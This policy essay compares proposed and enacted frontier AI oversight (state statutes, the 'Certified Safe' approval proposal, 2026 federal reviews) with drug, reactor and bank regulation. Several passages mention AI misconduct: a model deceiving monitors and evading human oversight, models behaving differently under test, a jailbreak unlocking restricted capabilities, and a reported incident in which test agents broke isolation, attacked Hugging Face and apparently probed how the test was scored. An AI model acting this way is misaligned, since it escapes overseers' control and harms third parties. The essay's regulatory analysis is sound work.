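A more serious difficulty is that a small firm could produce a dangerous model. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI", models at or beyond the current cutting edge and models above some level of risk. A spending trigger suits the first meaning because it finds the companies doing something new, but it doesn't suit the second because capabilities that once required a billion dollars get cheaper. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if progress no longer depends chiefly on enormous training runs, many more companies may produce frontier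 models by a variety of methods, and regulators will find them harder to track.

Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede the point. They argue that firms at the frontier would still need special oversight even if dangerous capabilities became common, but admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Restricting who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier models. How much the gap matters depends on how quickly smaller firms catch up. If they can cheaply reproduce a dangerous capability a year after the leaders, a spending trigger gives the government about a year of useful warning but doesn't let it control the capability's spread.

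Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a mixed design, in which a model brings the firm under the law but the duties cover the whole firm. A statute could, for example, apply to every developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, although counting operations would still be difficult. It would cover a model like o1-mini if its developer had also trained a larger model above the threshold.

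### What California, New York and Illinois chose

The three states that have passed broad frontier AI laws all base coverage first on the model and then on the size of the firm. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which addresses some of the criticism that thresholds ignore post-training. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

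New York adopted California's revenue test in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act. The first version, which she signed in December 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered smaller models made by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments also reduced the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

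Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same two thresholds and adds mandatory audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
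| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Quarterly | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Responsible office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

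All three laws mainly require companies to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In California and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Companies are legally required to follow their own frameworks, so the state enforces commitments that each company chose. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

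New York has gone furthest towards creating a specialist regulator. Its new office is part of the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, has power to make rules, and already runs a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help the office review the companies' frameworks. The centre's work could eventually give New York an independent opinion on particular models, although the law does not require state approval before a release.

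Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency and framework requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit resembles one part of a bank examination, but the auditor cannot order the developer to change anything and does not have to determine whether a model is safe or whether the developer's promises were adequate.

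All three laws look like Ball and Ramakrishnan's mixed design, but their duties are narrower. The California and Illinois legislatures wrote most of these duties around frontier models. A company's framework has to cover its frontier models, and the company must report incidents involving them, but the statutes only encourage reports about other models. A large developer could therefore leave a small, capable reasoning model out of its framework if the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The stolen training method is another gap. A framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights, but neither statute lists secret methods among the things the company must protect.

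A revenue test also covers different companies from the research-spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. A laboratory funded by investors could spend $3 billion a year on research and have no revenue. If it trained a model above the threshold, it would be a frontier developer with some disclosure and reporting duties, but it would not need a safety framework. A spending test would cover it from the start. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just passes the revenue test.

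California's legislators expected their definitions to go out of date. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, considering how easily outsiders can verify whom they cover. The legislature would still have to amend the statute to make any change. The legislators also noted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

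Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, because developers operate nationwide and the laws are so similar. The statutes are not entirely secure, because a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Congress has not passed a standard of its own.

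### An unreleased model that does research

Much depends on these choices. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on research. In March it finishes training a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to release the model in October. Until then, it runs several hundred copies internally to design experiments, write training code and monitor the next model's training.

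If the law, like drug approval, applied only to sale, the agency might not examine the model until the autumn. By then the model would have spent months shaping its successor, possibly including the successor's flaws. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to test, before deployment, whether a model could help build another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. That test would have come in March if internal research counted as deployment, and in October otherwise.

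A regime modelled on nuclear licensing would start earlier, because the developer would need a licence just to run the model. An inspector in the data centre could see that copies of the model were in use. But a licence tied to a site would be a poor fit, because the developer, unlike a reactor's owner, could move the copies to rented computers in another state over a weekend.

Bank-style supervisors would already know the company before March. They could ask who can stop the copies, who checks the code they write, and whether the same model both does the work and monitors it. They could object to the arrangement even if no rule mentioned it. This assumes that the supervisors understand the research well enough to see what is wrong with it.

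Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would also cover the company from the beginning. In the periodic reports they suggest, the company would have to disclose the model's major new capabilities, and it might have to report the decision to hand over so much of its research. But if the law required only disclosure, officials would know only what the company told them.

California's current law does not require the release report in March, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. The framework must still explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the business, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The company would send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, probably within three months. If the model deceived the company's monitors outside a test, and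 this materially increased the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. In Illinois, an auditor would also check from 2028 whether the company had followed its framework. Neither statute lets an official order the company to switch off the copies.

Suppose the copies then discover a method that lets the company train a stronger successor with only 5 × 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should count as covered because a covered model helped create it. The California and Illinois definitions contain no such rule. If the research that produced the method does not count towards the successor's training, the company's most powerful model is not a frontier model in either state, and the company's safety framework does not have to mention it. Under the spending trigger, the company's duties would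 stay the same.

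## Permission before release

The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require a developer to get permission before it releases a model, but most proposals for an "FDA for AI" would. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, uses the word "gate" for a point that a firm may not pass without its permission. Regulators of drugs, reactors and banks all use gates of this kind.

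### Entry procedures for drugs, reactors and banks

Before a drug company gives a new molecule to anyone, it must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. It may start the trial 30 days later unless the agency puts it on hold. An ethics committee must also approve the plan. Phase I usually involves 20 to 100 people, Phase II up to several hundred, and Phase III between 300 and 3,000. A single phase can last from a few months to four years, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models in a similar way. About one in ten drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market.

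After the trials, the company applies for approval. The FDA spends up to 60 days checking that the application is complete. For a new molecule, it then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug would be a significant advance in treating a serious condition. Under a pilot programme that began in 2025, the agency promises decisions on a few selected drugs in one to two months. If it refuses an application, it lists the deficiencies and the company can try again. The application fee was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, a tiny fraction of the cost of the research. Published estimates of that cost, including failed candidates, run from about $1 billion to more than $2 billion for each approved drug.

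A company that licenses a reactor in two steps first gives the NRC a preliminary safety analysis and an environmental report. NRC staff question the company about them, and an independent committee of reactor experts may give its opinion before the agency issues a construction permit. Kairos Power applied in autumn 2021 to build a small test reactor in Tennessee and received its permit in December 2023. It then needed a separate operating licence. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia chose a single combined licence to build and operate two large reactors. They applied in March 2008, received the licence in February 2012, and got permission to load fuel into the first reactor in August 2022. The two reactors cost more than $30 billion, mostly because of trouble during construction. Licensing work can also be expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, reported spending more than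 $500 million to prepare one design for certification.

In 2019 Congress ordered a third route, known as Part 53, because the older rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water and suit other designs badly. It set a deadline of the end of 2027 for the final version, and the NRC published a proposed one in October 2024. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on any application to extend the life of an existing one. The NRC has until November 2026 to put these limits into final rules. If it misses a deadline for deciding an application, it loses fees, but the application does not take effect automatically, whereas a drug application did under the 1938 Act.

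People who want to open a national bank send the OCC a business plan, financial projections and details of the proposed owners and managers. The OCC aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. Its first approval is conditional, and the founders still have to raise the capital, hire staff, set up systems and satisfy examiners who visit before the bank opens. The FDIC decides separately whether to insure the deposits, and considers the bank's capital, its likely earnings, the character of its managers and the risk to the insurance fund. It generally expects a new bank to keep capital of at least 8 per cent of its assets for the first three years, so even a small bank may need to raise $20 million to $30 million. After the 2008 financial crisis, officials became more cautious and low interest rates made small banks less profitable. For years only a handful of new banks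 opened annually, compared with more than 100 a year before.

The bank procedure is the quickest of the three, partly because the applicant has nothing to test. Officials judge the applicant's people and plans, and rely on examiners to catch anything the officials missed. In the drug and reactor procedures, most of the time and money goes into producing evidence.

### Why a veto makes firms test

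Many companies would run some tests even if no agency required them, to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. Carpenter and Ezell's theory of approval regulation explains why companies test more when an agency requires tests and can refuse permission based on the results.

Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from a new product. There is a 10 per cent chance that the product has a hidden defect that would cause $2 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay only $100 million. A $50 million test would always reveal the defect. If the company sells the product untested, it can expect to make $490 million ($500 million less a tenth of $100 million). If it tests the product and sells it only if it is safe, it can expect to make $400 million (nine-tenths of $500 million less the cost of the test). It will therefore skip the test, even though testing would spare other people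 an expected $190 million of harm.

Suppose an agency forbids the sale of untested products. Selling without a test is now worth nothing and testing is still worth $400 million, so the company tests. The agency does not need to suspect this product, and may never need to refuse it. Requiring companies to report test results would not have the same effect, because a company could still save money by running no tests.

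Approval regulation can also keep harmless products off the market. By the same arithmetic, if the required tests cost more than $450 million, the company would abandon a product that was 90 per cent likely to be harmless. A veto works best when the tests are informative and cheap compared with the product's value.

*Certified Safe* argues that any agency with the power to recall a product amounts to an approval agency, since it would also effectively control whether the product reaches the market. But a recall puts the burden on officials, who have to find a danger and justify acting on it while the company goes on earning money from the product. Requiring approval before release shifts that burden to the company, which has to find the evidence before it can earn anything from the product.

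### How frontier AI fits the theory

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation depends on the agency's ability to identify the product, measure its risks, observe the testing and enforce the limits it sets. They conclude that simply copying the drug regime would work poorly for frontier AI, although they expect better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation to help.

A model's weights are easier to identify than a drug, because a computer can calculate a short code from the file, and the code changes if anyone alters a single number. But the weights are only part of what people use, so an agency would have to approve them together with particular safeguards, tools and settings, and decide which later changes required a new application.

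The risks of AI models are much harder to measure than those of drugs. A drug trial compares treated with untreated patients and can show that a side effect harms roughly one patient in 200. Carpenter and Ezell describe many AI risks as cases of "Knightian uncertainty", in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. Whether a model contributes to a catastrophe depends on who uses it, what they attempt and how well their targets are defended. A test may show that a model can find software flaws better than most experts, but not how often someone will use this ability to shut down a hospital. An agency could still set limits on abilities, but it would then have to refuse some models without knowing how likely they were to do damage. This makes the standard of proof especially important.

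For a regulator, AI's clearest advantage over medicine is in testing. A regulator cannot easily repeat a three-year drug trial, but with a copy of a model it can rerun many of the developer's tests within days. The *Certified Safe* proposal relies on this. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat a representative sample of the tests, without telling the developer in advance which ones. It would still have to make sure that the developer released the same model that was submitted for testing. If a model behaved differently during tests than in use, the results could also mislead both the regulator and the developer.

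Regulators can enforce limits on an American company that runs a model on its own servers, but they largely can't once copies of the weights are public or stolen. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that responsibility may be spread among several companies. One may train a model, another fine-tune it, and a third connect it to the tools that make it dangerous, so an order to the first company may come too late to prevent the harm.

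If a model stays on its developer's servers, an agency could probably identify what it was approving, check the tests and enforce most of the limits it set. It would have much more trouble working out how dangerous the model was.

### The stages in "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* tries to solve part of this problem by starting the review before training. It adapts the FAA's procedure for certifying new types of aircraft, and describes a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" within the Department of Energy. Any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 operations would go through five phases.

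| Phase | What happens | What the agency needs or issues at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses its plans informally with the agency | A report of planned computation, which releases most smaller projects from the process |
| Before training | The developer applies to train the model, and a board of officials and independent experts checks the application | A training authorization |
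| Training | The agency monitors training while both sides plan the safety tests | A list of safety requirements, a test plan and the finished model |
| Showing compliance | The developer runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement; the agency checks its work | Permission to deploy, with conditions and instructions for continued safety |
| After deployment | The developer repeats tests and reports incidents, and the agency inspects | No further gate, but the agency can suspend or revoke permission |

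The application to train would describe the model, its training schedule, its safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also include a forecast of the model's abilities at various points during training. If the model performed outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise the forecast and perhaps strengthen its security. The board could stop the training in an extreme case, such as when a model matched the best in the world after a third of its training and was expected to improve substantially.

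These predictions would give officials useful information, and the developer would have reasons to make them accurately. It would have to pay for unnecessary security if it predicted too much ability, and would risk a pause if it predicted too little. The obvious weakness, acknowledged in the proposal, is that some abilities appear without anyone predicting them.

The safety requirements are a larger gap. FAA rules are very specific. For example, once a two-engine airliner has climbed to 400 feet after take-off, it must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. *Certified Safe* recommends that AI requirements also be specific, that each be testable, and that together they cover every important danger. It does not list these requirements, and it warns that very precise ones could miss important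 dangers while appearing to guarantee safety.

The aviation record is also less reassuring than the proposal suggests. The proposal supports the FAA's method by citing a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017. The agency had left much of the review to Boeing employees, and its staff did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. An AI regulator would likewise have to assess software that changes how a machine behaves.

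Development has also sped up since the proposal, which assumed that a developer would release a new generation every year or two. In late June 2026, OpenAI was still limiting GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and by early September it had submitted another model, Astra, for government review. At that speed, the agency might be examining one model while the developer was already training its successor.

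### Voluntary reviews and compulsory shutdowns

Developers do not need approval from any American agency to release a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers voluntarily submit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all taken part, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The center's findings may persuade a developer to change a model.

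President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second voluntary review, for cybersecurity. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the order as a response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws far better than people. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would harm American competitiveness. The final order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could complete the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He also wrote that the review was meant for significant advances in cyber capabilities, not every new version of a model.

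According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials measure a model's cyber capabilities in a classified test. A participating developer then gives the government access before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer also helps choose those partners. The order does not give officials the power to block a release.

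On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could restrict a model without an approval law by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a jailbreak that gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using the models, and the company responded by switching both off for every customer.

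The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again from 28 June and lifted the controls on both models two days later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also announced that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, although the June order had disclaimed any power of approval.

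The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become normal procedure. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

These restraints had the force of a veto, but no rule specified which tests would satisfy the government, so Anthropic could not have prepared for the decision as a drug company prepares for the FDA. The episode also shows how hard it is to identify the product. Anthropic had released a model with safeguards, and the government objected to what the model could do without them. OpenAI's response somewhat supports the idea that a power to recall products also influences their release. It held back GPT-5.6 when asked to,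 and it may well have had Anthropic's experience in mind.

### Secret criteria and free speech

Officials finished the framework for the voluntary reviews by 1 August. The leading developers had not seen its details before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. More than a month later, the framework was still confidential, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the reviews' results or disclose who had taken part. Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process productive.

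Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and outsiders cannot comment on the standard as they usually can when an agency writes one. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to pass and might help attackers. The government could still publish the general kinds of ability it is looking for.

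A related criticism is that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and its application. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. It also recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes would leave the final decision with officials, although the extra checks would take time and money.

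The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, opposes an FDA for AI but considers the current arrangement worse in some respects. A formal agency created by Congress would have to give public reasons and let companies appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over another company's claim, which the government supported only with verbal evidence. Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case is weak evidence for that prediction, because cooperating did not protect the company. By Cato's own account, Anthropic said it had worked with government testers and received assurances that the model was safe.

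Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also favour legislation. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue that "presidential regulation" of this kind is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. But a statute can also be ineffective. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that included a power to block a dangerous model, but set the threshold for using it so high that critics doubted anyone ever would. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

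Cato adds that the risk of political retaliation is particularly high for AI because people use it to create expressive content. American courts are very suspicious of any requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that such a scheme must put the burden of proof on the censor, impose only a brief delay and provide a prompt decision by a court. In 1999 a federal appeals court applied the same principles and struck down export controls on encryption software, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls, so the decision is not binding precedent.

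It is unclear whether courts would extend this protection to a model's weights. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The objection is probably stronger against rules about what a model may output than against limits on its ability to break into computers. The requirements described in *Certified Safe* cover bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic harm, so they would be easier to challenge than a review limited to cyber capabilities. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a judge would make a challenge to either less likely to succeed.

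### A breach during testing

Requiring permission before release would not have prevented one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, which happened during a test. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but many of them coordinated and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

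Permission to release a model determines who outside the company may use it. Hugging Face was harmed during a test, so a later decision about release would not have prevented the harm. The voluntary review created in June would not have helped either, because it gives officials access to a model but places no conditions on the developer's own tests. An approval regime could increase the danger if regulators required many more tests of hacking ability and considered only the results.

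Drug and reactor regulators already control dangerous tests. The FDA reviews a trial before it starts because the trial itself may injure people, and a company may not load fuel into a reactor, even to test it, without the NRC's permission. An AI agency could require permission for the most hazardous tests. It would ask what the AI agents could connect to, who would watch them and how quickly someone could stop them. *Certified Safe* proposes part of this. Its board would approve safety measures before training, and developers would run dangerous experiments in protected environments.

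Reviewing the plans would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated, and an official who read its description of the test might well have agreed. Someone would have had to check the isolation independently. Requiring permission for every test would also be slow, because developers test their models constantly. It might be more practical to license the testing facility, much as the NRC licenses a research reactor, and have inspectors try to get past its barriers before the developer runs the most dangerous tests there.

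## How much proof each regime demands

An agency that can refuse permission needs a standard for deciding when to grant it. For drugs, reactors and banks, Congress wrote these standards only as short phrases, which agencies and courts have interpreted for decades. The standards differ in what must be proved, how convincingly, and whether the company or the agency must prove it.

### Drugs: substantial evidence

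The drug statute defines "substantial evidence" as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The FDA doesn't require certainty, but doctors' impressions of a drug are not enough, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973).

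A well-controlled trial usually assigns patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, without telling patients or doctors who received which. This separates the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. The company chooses its main measure of success in advance. By convention, the trial succeeds if an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of doing as well. The effect must also be large enough to matter to patients.

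Because the statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, the FDA long expected two successful trials. An ineffective drug would pass two independent trials only about one time in 1,600. In 1997 Congress expressly allowed the agency to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. By 2024, 66 per cent of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre relied on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

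In February 2026 two senior FDA officials tried to make a single pivotal trial the default for drug approval, announcing the change in a medical journal (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that this was a change in policy, since the statute already allowed single-trial approvals. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that such approvals might not increase much, but that the FDA would now have to tell a company why a second trial was needed.

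Both officials have since left. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in June, gives the agency's latest position. It describes two ways a company can rely on a single trial. The company can support the trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from related trials. Otherwise, the trial itself must be "highly persuasive", with an important outcome such as survival, little missing data and consistent results across groups of patients. Evidence from early-phase research may then be enough to confirm it.

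Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) calls one trial with confirmatory evidence the new default. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) says the draft endorses no default, and adds that the acting commissioner has since pointed to the agency's guidance database as the place to find its policies. The second reading fits the draft better, because FDA reviewers may still recommend another trial if the first leaves out some of the intended patients or provides too little evidence on safety. One trial is now a routine basis for approval, but a company can't insist on it.

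The number of trials also matters less than it seems, because the risk of error depends on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. About 90 working drugs will pass, along with 22 or 23 of the 900 worthless ones, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are worthless. If half the drugs work, the proportion falls below 3 per cent. The FDA therefore says it may demand a stricter result when scientists know little about the disease and the drug. It may accept a weaker one for a deadly disease with no good treatment, where rejecting a useful drug would also lead to deaths.

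The FDA judges safety separately. All drugs have harmful effects, so a "safe" drug is one whose benefits outweigh its risks for the use on its label. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about the unproven cancer remedy laetrile, the Supreme Court refused to exempt drugs for dying patients from these requirements.

The company carries the burden of proof until approval. To withdraw a drug as unsafe after that, the FDA must first produce evidence that raises serious doubt about its safety, and the company must then answer that doubt.

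### Reactors: reasonable assurance of adequate protection

Nuclear law sets both a level of safety and how confident the regulator must be that a plant meets it. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the NRC's regulations require "reasonable assurance" that a plant can operate without endangering the public. The agency normally presumes that a plant is safe enough if it meets the detailed regulations, but it can demand more.

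Neither phrase has a number attached. When the owner of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey applied to run it for another 20 years, opponents argued that the NRC needed 95 per cent confidence in the thickness of a corroded steel containment shell. The commission replied in 2009 that reasonable assurance depended on technical judgement and compliance with the regulations, and did not correspond to any percentage.

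In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. It may weigh costs only when it requires more safety than that. The court also accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

An applicant for a reactor licence carries the burden of proof, even on an issue an opponent raises, though the opponent must first offer enough support to justify a hearing. Once the plant has its licence, the burden partly shifts to the NRC, which generally has to show that a new requirement would add substantial protection at a justifiable cost, unless the plant needs the change to comply with existing rules or provide adequate protection.

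The commission did adopt numerical limits on risk in 1986, but as goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. At the time, that limit was about five deaths per ten million people a year. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes, or about two in a million a year.

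NRC staff use simpler guidelines in daily work. Serious damage to the core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. If each of the roughly 95 American reactors just met the first guideline, the country could expect about one damaged core per century. A plant whose estimated risk exceeds these guidelines does not automatically lose its licence.

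Nobody can test a reactor for 10,000 years, so engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the generators fail independently, the plant would lose all power about once in 100,000 years. But a single event can disable several generators, as the tsunami at Fukushima did in 2011 when it disabled almost all of them. Engineers can include such common causes in their calculations, but only the ones they have thought of.

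### Banks: unsafe or unsound practices

People who want to open a bank must persuade officials that their plan is sound. Once the bank is open, the burden of proof moves to the agency, which must show that a practice is "unsafe or unsound" before it can order the bank to stop on that ground. Congress never defined the phrase. According to Tarullo, Congress has also never specified how safe banks should be, and regulators cannot directly measure a bank's risk of failure. They rely on substitutes such as its capital and ready cash.

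Courts have often used a definition by John Horne, who chaired the agency overseeing savings associations when Congress passed the 1966 sanctions. It covers conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that could lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage if it continued. In *Groos National Bank v. OCC* (1978), a federal appeals court held that Congress had left the agencies to develop the term's meaning.

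Three years later the same court set a limit in the *Gulf Federal* case. A regulator had objected to how a savings association charged interest under its loan contracts, arguing that the public might lose confidence in the association. The court rejected that argument because accepting it would have led to "open-ended supervision". Some later decisions asked whether an institution's conduct threatened its financial stability.

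The OCC and FDIC proposed a narrower definition in October 2025 and adopted it with modest changes in a final rule (Federal Register, 2026) that takes effect on 2 November 2026. A practice must still be imprudent by generally accepted standards. It must also either have already done material harm or be likely, if continued, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Horne's definition required only a possible consequence.

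Some of the 36 comments on the proposal asked the agencies to define "likely" as at least 51 per cent. The agencies refused, saying that harm must be more than possible but that nobody can quantify future events so precisely. They dropped the plan to apply the definition to individuals. Under that plan, a reckless lender at a huge bank could have escaped punishment, because such a lender would rarely endanger the whole bank, and then moved to a small bank and done the same. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

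Examiners can intervene earlier with a "matter requiring attention", which identifies a problem the bank has to correct. They need only reasonably expect that an imprudent practice would cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. The agencies claim this standard would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, because in 2022 examiners could have foreseen the rise in interest rates that damaged it. Critics of the rule replied that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often be too late, and will miss dangers that are improbable but very large.

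### When to allow something that may be dangerous

Decision theory offers a way to compare these standards. Let *p* be the probability that a product is safe, *B* the benefit of allowing it if it is safe, and *L* the loss from allowing it if it is not. Allowing it is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and refusing it is worth nothing. An agency should therefore allow the product when

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

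The values below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Product | Benefit if safe (*B*) | Loss if unsafe (*L*) | Allow if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pill for mild headaches | $100 million | $900 million | 90% |
| A drug for a fatal cancer with no other treatment | $900 million | $100 million | 10% |
| A frontier model | $10 billion | $1 trillion | About 99% |

The FDA's flexibility about deadly diseases follows the same logic, but the new banking rule follows it less well. Suppose a practice would earn a bank $10 million if all went well and destroy $990 million if it didn't. By the formula, supervisors should stop it once the probability of disaster exceeds 1 per cent, but few people would call a disaster with that probability "likely". Supervisors could fill part of this gap by issuing a matter requiring attention if the disaster is reasonably foreseeable.

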